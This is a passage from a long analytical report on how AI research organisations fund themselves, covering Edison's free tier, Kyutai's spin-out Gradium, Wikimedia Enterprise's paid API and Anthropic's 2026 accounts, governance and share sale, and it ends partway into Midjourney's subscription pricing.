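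Edison announced the change to its academic tier alongside a new version of Kosmos for drug companies and a partnership with one of them, Incyte. Academics may apply to use the new version, but their free credits are for the older one and the smaller agents. According to Edison Scientific's *Agents*, an ordinary literature question uses one credit and a more thorough one uses five, so a user with 10 free credits a month can ask between two and ten questions. Edison promised an updated free tier for academics "in a few months", but seems not to have announced one by early December.

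### Did the investors end the free tier?

Cost alone might explain the cut. *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026* (White, 2026) reports that the platform had 65,000 users in April. If 5,000 of them were academics who each ran Kosmos three times a month, Edison would be giving away 15,000 runs a month, worth $3 million at $200 each. That is $36 million a year, more than half of what Edison had raised. Edison has not published its cost per run, but it called $200 a heavy discount.

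FutureHouse could not have afforded this either, since it spent only $9.5 million in 2024. If it had kept the platform, it would have had to limit free use of Kosmos or find a donor to pay for it.

Outside ownership matters more when computing is scarce. Edison said it would widen access to the new Kosmos "as capacity becomes available". Until then, a run it gives to an academic is one it cannot sell to a drug company, and its shareholders bear the loss. A nonprofit would also be tempted to favour paying customers, because their money would fund its research, but its board could put academics first without justifying the lost profit to investors.

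An investor-owned company can therefore withdraw its free tier unless it has signed a contract to keep it. FutureHouse could have asked for such a contract when it handed over the platform, for example one that set a minimum number of free credits for academics and let FutureHouse run the service again if Edison stopped providing them. Neither organisation has mentioned a condition of this kind, and Edison's published commitment was only to "a generous free tier", without saying how much free use that would include.

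### Kyutai and Gradium

Kyutai started with much more money than FutureHouse. It launched in November 2023 with nearly €300 million in backing. Iliad, the telecoms group founded by Xavier Niel, and CMA CGM, the shipping group run by Rodolphe Saadé, provided €100 million each. Schmidt added an undisclosed amount, as Patel (2023) reported for Bloomberg.

The three backers' contributions to Kyutai were gifts, although news reports said they would "invest" and Kyutai's press release used similar language. In a launch-day post, Kyutai (2023) called them its "generous founding donors". Some of Iliad's money may have returned to it as payment for services, because Kyutai planned to train its models on computers owned by Iliad's subsidiary Scaleway. Part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came back to Microsoft in the same way.

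Kyutai published its models for anyone to download and allowed commercial use. Its Moshi model holds a spoken conversation without first turning speech into text, which reduces the delay before it answers. Many companies tried the models, but Kyutai co-founder Neil Zeghidour saw that these companies could not raise the quality enough for their needs. He told Sifted, in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025), that starting a company "was not at all the plan to start with".

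Zeghidour founded Gradium in September 2025 with Laurent Mazaré and Alexandre Défossez, who were also on Kyutai's original team of six, and Olivier Teboul, a former Google engineer. Gradium sells voice models to businesses. By December it had about a dozen paying customers, who used the models for tasks such as voicing video game characters and doing the work of medical secretaries.

That month it announced its $70 million seed round, led by the venture firms FirstMark and Eurazeo. Investors received shares in exchange for the full amount. In July 2026 Nvidia and others brought the total to $100 million, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Joins $100 Million Bet on Gradium Voice AI* (2026).

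### Donors who also bought shares

Kyutai's three main backers, Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, all invested in Gradium. *Gradium Raises €60 Million in Series Seed Financing* (2025), from Goodwin, the law firm that advised Gradium, lists them among the investors. Their gifts to Kyutai had come through Niel's and Saadé's companies and Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

They get no return on their gifts to Kyutai, but they bought the Gradium shares hoping for one. They have kept giving since they invested. In January 2026, Kyutai (2026) thanked Iliad, CMA CGM and Schmidt Sciences as its donors.

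The gifts are unlikely to have been a way of preparing a profitable investment, given the sums involved. If a donor gave €100 million and later bought €5 million of shares, the shares would have to reach 21 times their purchase price to cover both amounts. An investor interested only in profit could have bought shares in another voice company without making a gift.

A donor with shares in Gradium has a reason to prefer research that helps Gradium. There is little sign so far that this incentive has narrowed Kyutai's work. Kyutai lists among its recent projects a model that writes down the notes in recorded music and another that simulates a multiplayer video game.

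In 2017, Musk complained to OpenAI's founders that he might be providing free funding for their start-up. Kyutai's donors got a chance to invest in the company spun out of their lab, which may have made the spin-out easier for them to accept. Someone who gives a lab a few thousand euros is unlikely to get the same offer. Schmidt was also the main donor to FutureHouse, but Edison's announcement does not name him as an investor and describes the individuals who took part only in general terms.

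### What Kyutai gets from Gradium

Kyutai owns shares in Gradium, according to Sifted, though neither has disclosed how many. Gradium gets access to the lab's continuing research and is supposed to create commercial value for the lab in return. Zeghidour says a nonprofit is difficult to keep viable because training AI takes such huge resources, and that Gradium "will enable us to sustain non-profit research".

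So far this is only a hope, because Kyutai gets no cash from its shares until Gradium pays a dividend or somebody buys them. Gradium's competitor ElevenLabs was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $6 billion in late 2025. If Gradium became worth $6 billion and Kyutai then held 5%, the stake would be worth $300 million, almost as much as the founding donors provided. If Gradium were sold for $100 million, a 5% stake would be worth at most $5 million, and perhaps nothing, because venture investors often have the right to recover their money first.

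New funding rounds also reduce the lab's percentage stake. If new shares make up 20% of the enlarged total, a 5% holding falls to 4%. Kyutai can avoid this only by spending donations on some of the new shares.

A royalty would pay Kyutai sooner, even if Gradium was still losing money. At 5% of sales, Kyutai would receive $1 million a year once Gradium's annual sales reached $20 million. Investors tend to dislike royalties because they take cash from a young company when it most needs it. A lab could ask for a small royalty and a smaller shareholding, which would give it some early income and still let it benefit if the company did very well.

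### When outside investors own the seller

A company with its own shares can help a lab keep its researchers nearby. Ai2's leading model-builders left for Microsoft, and as far as is known, Ai2 received nothing in return. Gradium's founders also wanted to build a commercial product, but they did so in a company that Kyutai partly owns and that still works with the lab. Edison's staff share an office with FutureHouse. A separate company also protects the charity's tax exemption.

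The lab can still lose much of its team. FutureHouse's May 2025 platform announcement listed nine authors, and at least eight of them later worked for Edison, including Rodriques and White. Half of Kyutai's original researchers co-founded Gradium. The new company can hire many more people with investors' money, but the lab has to replace experienced researchers on nonprofit salaries.

Research can move to the company as well. Rodriques and White planned for FutureHouse to do basic research while Edison developed and sold the AI scientist. Edison released Kosmos, the successor to FutureHouse's Robin system, as a product. In July 2026 Edison also began publishing its own research in *Edison Advances*, starting with a model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents. FutureHouse now uses Edison's technology for its work in biology. A donor who gave money to build an AI scientist might reasonably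 ask why investors should not pay for all of that work now.

Kyutai has kept more of its original role than FutureHouse has. It still publishes new voice models, including Pocket TTS, which reads text aloud and is small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. Gradium can set prices for its improved versions, but it cannot withdraw models people have already downloaded. FutureHouse's free platform was a hosted service, so its users depended on whoever ran it. But PaperQA, its agent for searching scientific papers, is open source, so users can keep running their copy whatever Edison charges, although they may have to pay for the language model it uses.

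Whether a lab gains financially from having outside investors depends on its share of the company. A charity that wholly owns the company selling its API access, as the Wikimedia Foundation does, keeps all the profit but has to find the starting capital itself. Suppose such a company would make a profit of $2 million a year, while one with $70 million from investors would make $50 million. If both paid out all their profits, the lab would need 4% of the larger company to receive the same income. With 10% it would receive $5 million, and with no shares or royalty it would receive nothing from the sales.

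The lab can negotiate best before the company raises money, while the lab still owns the technology and employs the people who understand it. At that point, it could ask for shares, a royalty or guaranteed free access for academics as a condition of the transfer. Someone who won't own shares in the company has to negotiate for the lab, which is difficult to arrange when the lab's founders are also starting the company.

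## Wikimedia Enterprise: a paid API owned by a charity

The Wikimedia Foundation, the San Francisco charity that runs Wikipedia, set up Wikimedia Enterprise, a company that has sold businesses API access to Wikipedia's articles since 2021. Unlike Edison and Gradium, the company raised no starting capital from outside investors, and its profit belongs to the charity. The articles are still free for everyone, including the businesses that pay for the API.

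Wikimedia doesn't train frontier AI models, so it avoids an AI lab's largest cost. But it has tested charging businesses for a service when the underlying product is free, which Ai2 has barely tried. Its accounts show how much those businesses will pay.

### A company with one owner

Wikimedia Enterprise is a limited liability company (LLC) owned by the Foundation. No outside investor has a claim on its profits or can press it to raise prices or drop its free tier. The Foundation announced the service in March 2021 and opened it that October. It grew out of an older paid feed that sent Wikipedia's latest changes to search engines.

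The company owed $8,000 in tax on a pre-tax profit of $3.86 million in the year to June 2025, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's annual report. An ordinary corporation would have owed about $811,000 at the federal rate of 21%. The LLC is therefore probably not taxed as a corporation, unlike the taxable subsidiaries that lawyers often recommend to charities. By default, American tax law treats an LLC with a single owner as part of that owner, so the tax would then depend on whether the sales count as the charity's unrelated business.

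Enterprise pays tax only on its income from professional services. The Foundation evidently considers Enterprise's subscription income exempt, perhaps because distributing an encyclopedia is close to its educational mission. The IRS would not have to accept the same argument from an AI lab just because Wikimedia files this way.

### What customers pay for

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. The Foundation therefore can't charge for the articles themselves, so it charges for delivering them quickly, reliably and in a form that software can use.

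A company that doesn't want to pay can scrape Wikipedia, using a program to download its web pages, or use the Foundation's public APIs, which limit how fast anyone can make requests. Enterprise also has a free tier, which many more individuals and organisations use than the paid one. The paid tier is for customers who need very high volume or speed and want a contract that guarantees the service.

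Customers also save engineering work. Wikipedia's tables hold election results, financial figures and sports standings, but their merged cells and irregular layouts are hard for software to read. Wikimedia Enterprise's *2025 Year in Review* describes a new feature that converts these tables into structured data. Another feature links each citation to the part of the article it supports, so that a chatbot can check a claim against its source. Enterprise has also added a score that estimates whether a passage is missing a needed citation, and another that flags articles whose existing sources may be unreliable.

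A large technology company could build all this itself, but it would have to keep its software working as Wikipedia changes, and a subscription may cost less than a few engineers. Enterprise also tells customers that its profits mean "we are here to stay". That matters to a business that builds a product on someone else's API, as users of Edison found when Edison's terms changed twice in six months.

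Some customers may also be paying to reduce the risk that their access will be slowed. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation now slows access for certain scrapers while charging companies such as Google and Meta.

### Who the customers are

In June 2022, Google became the first paying customer, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, received free access. The Foundation said at the time that it would turn to smaller companies and rely on many customers each paying a little.

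Enterprise still had only 13 commercial customers in June 2025, including some that were trying out the service or paying in kind. New customers that year included Ecosia, a search engine, and Pleias, which trains open AI models. Revenue averaged about $640,000 per customer, so Enterprise looks like a business with a few customers paying a lot.

In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Wikimedia Foundation announced deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the AI search company Perplexity. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* notes that the Foundation did not disclose the financial terms. Some of the five may have been paying before the announcement, since Enterprise lets customers stay anonymous. The Foundation has since added Firecrawl, which sells tools for collecting web data to AI developers.

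### Revenue, costs and surplus

Enterprise's revenue grew only slightly at first, from $3.2 million in 2022–23 to $3.4 million in 2023–24, according to The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. It more than doubled the following year. The table uses Enterprise's own accounts, and each year ends in June.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.35 million | $8.30 million |
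| Hosting, software and customer support | $0.84 million | $1.16 million |
| Staff | $1.75 million | $2.10 million |
| Contractors, overheads and other costs | $1.17 million | $1.18 million |
| Income tax | $0.03 million | $0.01 million |
| Profit or loss | −$0.43 million | $3.85 million |
| Share of the Foundation's revenue | 1.8% | 4.0% |

The 2023–24 share is Enterprise's sales as a proportion of the Wikimedia Foundation's total revenue, which was $185.4 million according to its audited accounts. Donations made up more than 90% of that total. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals* groups Enterprise with donations as the Foundation's main source of revenue, which greatly overstates Enterprise's importance.

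In 2024–25, Enterprise's revenue rose by $4.9 million and its costs by $0.7 million, so it kept about 86 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Once it had built the service, it could supply another large customer at very little extra cost.

Much of the growth probably came from a few contracts. The Signpost reports that by November 2024, contracts were bringing in $400,000 more a month than a year earlier. Over twelve months that comes to $4.8 million, nearly the whole increase for the year.

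Enterprise made a total profit of $646,000 from January 2022 to June 2025. Subtracting the results in the table from that total gives a loss of about $2.8 million for the first 18 months. The accumulated loss reached about $3.2 million by June 2024, but the next year's profit more than covered it. The total may exclude some development costs, because the Foundation had announced the service nine months before January 2022. It includes a 15% charge for the Foundation's overheads.

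The Foundation could afford a loss of $3.2 million, less than 2% of one year's revenue. Edison and Gradium each raised more than twenty times as much from investors before either had shown a profit. Their products were more expensive to build, but Wikimedia's experience suggests that a charity with steady donations can start a modest API business without investors.

For 2025–26, Enterprise aimed to increase revenue by at least 10%, to about $9.1 million. That target equaled about 4.4% of the Foundation's total revenue that year, which was $207.5 million. Enterprise had just grown by 148%, so the low target may mean that the Foundation did not expect another jump like that.

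### The limit on sales

The Foundation will not let Enterprise supply more than 30% of its annual revenue. Its board stated the principle of financial independence in 2021, and the Foundation made the cap a formal policy in May 2025. It wants most of its money to keep coming from small donations by millions of readers, because a charity that depends on a few large companies may find it hard to refuse their requests.

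Enterprise earns far less than the limit allows. The Foundation's other revenue was about $199 million in 2024–25. If that stayed the same, Enterprise could earn about $85 million, ten times what it earned that year, before it reached 30% of total revenue. The dollar limit also depends on donations. If the other revenue fell by half, the limit would fall to about $43 million, so the Foundation could not fully replace the lost donations with sales unless it changed the policy.

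Wikimedia has no investors, so its cap limits how much it can rely on its customers, whereas OpenAI's cap limited investors' returns. Wikimedia's board could presumably repeal the policy, but it would have to do so openly, and volunteers follow the Foundation's finances closely.

Enterprise also reviews every paid-tier customer for human-rights risks, and notifies the Foundation's trustees before signing any agreement that is unusually large, has non-standard terms or could damage Wikimedia's reputation.

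These rules are a reasonable answer to the worry about dependence while sales are 4% of revenue. If every customer left, the Foundation would lose a far smaller share of its income than OpenAI did when Musk stopped giving in 2017. Enterprise itself is more fragile. At its 2024–25 costs, it would lose money if its revenue fell by more than about 47%, which could happen if two or three customers left.

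### Does a paid service fence off a commons?

Volunteers wrote Wikipedia for everybody to use, and a critic could say that the Foundation is now restricting access to it and charging a fee. The money goes to the Foundation, not to the volunteers.

The Foundation replies that the articles are as free as before. Enterprise argues that large companies should pay for their heavy use of Wikimedia's infrastructure so that donations do not subsidise their business. This is a good answer for the articles, since paying customers get no exclusive rights and anyone can still copy the text.

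However, any organisation with a free tier and a paid tier earns more if the free one is inconvenient. When the Foundation slows down scrapers, it protects its servers but also makes a subscription more attractive. There is little sign that it has limited free access to increase sales. It has no shareholders and only 4% of its revenue at stake, so it has less reason to do so than Edison had. Enterprise says it wants to give more researchers free access in 2026.

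The Foundation has also taken a legal position that would leave the articles free for AI companies to use. On October 29, 2026, it submitted a brief in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of the newspaper's articles to train chatbots. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) presents the brief as an attempt at compromise between the two sides. Under the Foundation's proposal, AI developers could keep training models on copied pages, but a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question would have to obey the page's licence. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had not yet accepted the brief in early November.

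Wikipedia's licence requires credit but not payment. Even if the court agreed with the Foundation, an AI company could use the articles without buying from Enterprise. It would have to tell its users where the information came from, and Enterprise's structured citations would make that easier.

### Automated traffic and lost readers

Enterprise's $3.9 million surplus in 2024–25 would cover less than 2% of the $208.5 million the Foundation spent the following year, when it ran a small deficit. In a December 2026 donation appeal to British readers, the Foundation warned that hardware was becoming more expensive, and it also cites the costs of security and automated traffic, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026). Critics on social media asked why an organisation with $328 million in assets needed their money.

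Automated traffic can also cause damage that subscriptions don't pay for. Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts, had a major outage in May 2026, which the Foundation later blamed on thousands of queries from OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI said it would work with the Foundation to investigate.

Enterprise says its long-term contracts have reduced the burden of scraping, because a company that receives the data directly has less need to download it page by page. It does not give a figure for the savings, so they can't be compared with subscription revenue. The contracts also don't stop other companies from scraping without paying. In its plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation says it will strengthen its protection against abusive bots and encourage reuse that "drives value back to Wikipedia, not just traffic away".

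Losing human readers could hurt Wikipedia much more than the bots do. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology group, summarises a study by the think tank Open Future and Wikimedia's Swiss chapter. For 25 years, search engines sent readers to Wikipedia, and a small proportion of them became editors or donors. According to the study, AI is breaking this cycle. People who get Wikipedia's information from a chatbot never see the donation banner or the edit button.

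The companies that buy from Enterprise may therefore be reducing donations, the Foundation's main source of income. If donations fell 2.3% from their 2023–24 total of $168 million, the loss would cancel out Enterprise's whole surplus. That is no reason to turn down the subscriptions, because these companies could use the articles anyway. But the payments may replace only part of the income the Foundation is losing.

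### What an AI lab could copy

A nonprofit lab that releases open weights could similarly sell a hosted version of its model. Anyone could download the model, while businesses would pay for speed, guaranteed uptime, support and tools that save them work. The lab could start small, fully own the company that sells access, and limit the share of its budget that comes from sales before it becomes too dependent on any customer.

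The lab would face stronger competition than Wikimedia does. Volunteers edit Wikipedia constantly, so a rival's copy is soon out of date and customers have reason to get the latest version from the Foundation. But a released model's weights do not change, so a cloud company's copy stays as good as the lab's own. The lab would need to release improved versions often or offer something the cloud company could not, such as help from the people who trained the model.

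Serving a model also costs much more than sending text. Hosting, software and support took only 14% of Enterprise's revenue in 2024–25, while a lab that charges $5 per million tokens and spends $3 serving them uses 60% of its revenue. At that rate, Enterprise's $8.3 million of revenue would have left $3.3 million, just enough to cover staff and other operating costs, with nothing for the charity.

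The biggest difference between Wikimedia Enterprise and an AI lab is the cost of making the product. About 277,000 volunteers contributed to Wikimedia's projects in 2024, and paying each of them $100 a year would have cost seven times Enterprise's surplus. An AI lab has to pay for each new model it trains. Enterprise's surplus for 2024–25 would have paid for about ten days of Ai2's work at its 2024 rate of spending. The same amount would more than double EleutherAI's annual budget of $2.8 million.

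## Anthropic and Midjourney: how far sales of access pay for research

Anthropic and Midjourney each pay for research largely by selling access to their models, on a scale that no nonprofit lab has tried. Both are for-profit companies, so a nonprofit lab could not copy their legal structure. Anthropic sells general-purpose language models and took tens of billions of dollars from investors before its sales came close to covering its costs. Midjourney sells an image generator, and its founder says it has never had an outside investor.

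### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. In October 2026 it filed a registration statement, which an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It amended the statement on November 2 to add its results for July to September.

The table's figures come from the amended filing, as reported in Sacra's *Anthropic* and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's ratios. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and some totals are slightly off because of rounding.

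| | Jan–March | April–June | July–Sept | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| All other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Anthropic made an operating profit in the spring but lost money again in the summer. It attributes most of the summer loss to two costs. It rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than renting under multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge, which used no cash that quarter, for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

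Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. The loss is a poor measure of research costs because about $94 billion of it came from notes and other financing that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, accounting rules required it to record a larger liability to those investors, though it paid them nothing. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

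### How much of the revenue comes from the API

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from customers who pay by use, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to Sacra. The API's share is probably somewhat lower than 79%, because usage charges also cover some work in Anthropic's own apps. A company with an enterprise account, for example, pays a fee for each seat plus API rates for what its staff use.

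Anthropic sets its API prices by model. In Sacra's list, Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. A job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 would cost 30 cents on Sonnet, 60 cents on Opus and $1.50 on Fable. Customers who can wait for their answers pay less.

Most of the money comes from businesses. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue over the twelve months to September, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Wikimedia, by comparison, limits revenue from all its paying customers combined to 30% of its total.

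Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to sell Claude to their cloud customers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that these sales bring in over two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue. They object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each company or how much it pays each one. These companies also sell computing to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each sale Anthropic keeps.

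### How much research the sales paid for

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate its margin exactly, because the $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure covers more than answering customers' requests. Sacra warns against treating the rest of the revenue as a margin.

Anthropic spent $34.5 billion in nine months and earned $33.2 billion from sales, which covered 96% of all its costs, including research. The shortfall was $1.26 billion, regardless of how it divided its computers between customers and researchers.

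The next table shows three ways to divide the computing bill. In each case, revenue first pays for serving customers and for all of Anthropic's other costs, including researchers' salaries. Whatever remains can pay for research computing.

| Part of computing used for customers | Cost of serving them | Revenue left after serving | Cost of research computing | Amount covered by sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
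| A quarter | $4.7 billion | 86% | $14.1 billion | $12.8 billion (91%) |
| Half | $9.4 billion | 72% | $9.4 billion | $8.1 billion (87%) |
| Three quarters | $14.1 billion | 58% | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion (73%) |

Even in the last case, Anthropic's margin is higher than the 40% a lab would keep if it charged $5 per million tokens and spent $3 serving them. In all three cases, Anthropic's customers paid for billions of dollars of research, far more than any donor has given a nonprofit lab.

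A nonprofit with the same sales would have had some higher costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and charitable donation charges, was 15% for July to September, or about $2.5 billion. After allowing for the donation charges, pay in shares must have been roughly $1.1 billion that quarter. A nonprofit would have to pay its staff more cash, accept that some would leave, or give them shares in a subsidiary, as OpenAI did.

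A nonprofit lab might also have lower revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue, or $1.7–2.3 billion over the nine months, which is more than its operating loss. A lab that caught all these customers early would have needed other funding to do the same research.

A nonprofit also couldn't spend the margin on any research it liked. Customers can move to a competitor when it releases a better or cheaper model, so a lab has to spend much of its research budget on its next product. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Sales rose anyway because customers used the models much more. If a lab spent its margin on safety studies or free science tools and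 let its models fall behind, that margin might soon shrink.

### What investors paid before customers did

A year earlier, Anthropic's sales fell far short of covering its research. In the first nine months of 2025, it had $2.5 billion in revenue and spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, not including salaries.

Investors covered the gap. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first round in May 2021, which raised $124 million before the company had a product. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who have also funded nonprofit labs through their philanthropy. The round raised nearly as much as the $137 million in cash that OpenAI's nonprofit received from donors in its whole history.

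Later investors paid far more. The table shows the largest rounds that Sacra describes.

| Date | Amount raised | Value of Anthropic, including the new money | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |

Sacra estimates that Anthropic had raised about $125 billion before its public share sale, and the investment-data company PitchBook (2026) gives $126.8 billion. Both totals include the $95 billion raised in February and May 2026. Investors had therefore supplied roughly $30 billion by the start of 2026, the year in which sales nearly caught up with costs.

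A nonprofit might have had to replace less than the full $30 billion, because Anthropic had not spent it all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites the filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. His total is higher than the other two, perhaps because it includes some financing that they leave out. By his figures, Anthropic had spent about $10 billion more than it had earned since 2021.

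The low point probably came earlier. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it may have used up as much as $17 billion by the end of 2025. That figure would be lower if it spent some of the $6.6 billion on equipment. A nonprofit on the same path would have needed perhaps $10–17 billion in gifts or loans before revenue from customers could cover its costs. That is three to five times the endowment of the foundation that supports Ai2.

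It is also close to the $10 billion that OpenAI's founders told Musk they would have to raise, so their 2017 estimate was better than it looks beside Anthropic's current spending. They were wrong mainly about what the money would buy. A similar sum got Anthropic to the point where customers paid for most of its research, but the research kept getting more expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in three months of 2026.

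### Why Anthropic needs more than its past losses

Anthropic's unspent money let it commit to buying computers years ahead. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. A week later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put the total at $900.9 billion.

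Anthropic's sales at their recent level would not cover its upcoming commitments and other costs. At the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, while commitments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months from September 30. If revenue stopped growing, about $11 billion would be left for other costs, which were running at about $23 billion a year in the summer, excluding computing and the donation charge. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly or use investors' money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on.

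A nonprofit would find this harder to replace than the money to cover early losses. A donor might agree to cover a lab's deficit for three years, but a cloud company that builds a data centre for one customer wants assurance that it will still be paid in year ten. A lab that cannot give that assurance has to rent short-term. Short-term rentals made up about half of Anthropic's computing costs from July to September and helped turn a profit into a loss. A nonprofit with thin reserves could therefore pay more than Anthropic for the same chips and have less of its revenue left for research.

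### What Anthropic's shareholders gave up

Anthropic raised this money while giving investors little say in how it operates. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Other parts of its structure restrict shareholders much more than this legal form does.

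The strongest restriction is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. The founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, enough to outvote all public shareholders combined.

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
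| A | The public and other investors | One per share, but a minority overall | Yes, with no cap |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | The same as class A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

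Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not really a safety body. Employees also have a financial interest in the share price. OpenAI's board had full legal authority over its company in November 2023 but still had to take Altman back when the staff threatened to leave. Trustees who tried to slow Anthropic down at great cost to its shareholders might face similar pressure.

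Investors gave up less than it might seem. Founders of large technology companies often keep most of the votes, and people who buy a few shares never expect to influence the board. The trust is more unusual because it keeps both the shareholders and the founders, with their special share, from controlling most board seats. But investors could see that Anthropic's managers wanted the company to grow and were succeeding, so for most of them the trust was a remote risk.

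### Giving up control and giving up profit

Anthropic's investors gave up control but kept an uncapped claim on profits, whereas OpenAI's early investors accepted limits on both. If Anthropic paid out $1 trillion, a shareholder with 1% of its shares would receive $10 billion, even without voting rights.

A cap of seven times the investment, like Microsoft's at OpenAI, would have taken away more than half the gain of someone who bought Anthropic shares in March 2025. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion then. If Sacra's valuation of $1.5 trillion is right, those shares would have been worth roughly 18 times as much by the public share sale in November 2026. This estimate accounts for dilution from the three later funding rounds and the public sale, but not from new shares issued to employees or note holders.

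So a nonprofit that sets up a subsidiary will probably find it easier to keep voting control than to cap investors' profits. It could hold a special share like the trust's, choose most of the directors and sell ordinary shares to investors. But the trust's share carries no claim on Anthropic's profits. A nonprofit that copied this arrangement exactly would still have to ask donors to fund its research, however much the subsidiary earned. It would also need to keep a good number of ordinary shares, as the OpenAI Foundation did.

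Anthropic's terms also reflect its bargaining position. By 2026 its sales had grown more than tenfold in a year, and investors were competing to invest. A nonprofit's new subsidiary with no revenue might have to offer investors board seats or a veto over major decisions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early backers invested before the companies had much to sell, but they were betting on researchers who were already well known.

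### The share sale of November 2026

The public sale tested how much investors minded having weak votes. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 825 million class A shares at $70–78 each. The next day, Anthropic (2026) set the final terms at 980 million shares for $83 each, above the proposed price range.

The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that the whole offering came to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion before fees. The rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

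Seven companies bought $26.0 billion of class N shares on the same terms, but without any votes. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm, all of which sell chips or computing or make the parts. Some of their money will probably come back to them as payment for equipment and services, much as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did. Google has the most roles. It owns part of Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud, competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, and has a contract to supply Anthropic with at least $121.3 billion of computing.

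Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion in all, more than three times what it had spent in the previous nine months. It promised no return to the investors who bought its shares. Mowshowitz notes that they should not expect dividends, so they will make money only if they later sell their shares for more than they paid.

### Midjourney's subscriptions

Midjourney, whose software makes pictures from written descriptions, sold subscriptions from the start and avoided the years of large losses that Anthropic had. David Holz, who had earlier co-founded the hand-tracking company Leap Motion, opened the software to the public in July 2022 and told The Register the next month that the lab was already profitable. He described it as self-funded at the time, and in August 2025 he said again that it had no investors.

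Midjourney publishes no accounts, so its finances are much less certain than Anthropic's. Press reports put its revenue at about $200 million in 2023, when it had around 40 employees. Disney and Universal put its 2024 revenue at $300 million in a copyright lawsuit they filed in June 2025. That is about twice what Ai2 spent that year, though the share Midjourney spent on research is not public.

In 2025 it sold four subscriptions, mainly distinguished by how much fast computing time they included.

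| Plan | Price per month | Fast computing time | Slower use at no extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 | About 3.3 hours | No |
| Standard | $30 | 15 hours | Unlimited |
| Pro | $60 | 30 hours | Unlimited |
| Mega | $120 | 60 hours | Unlimited |

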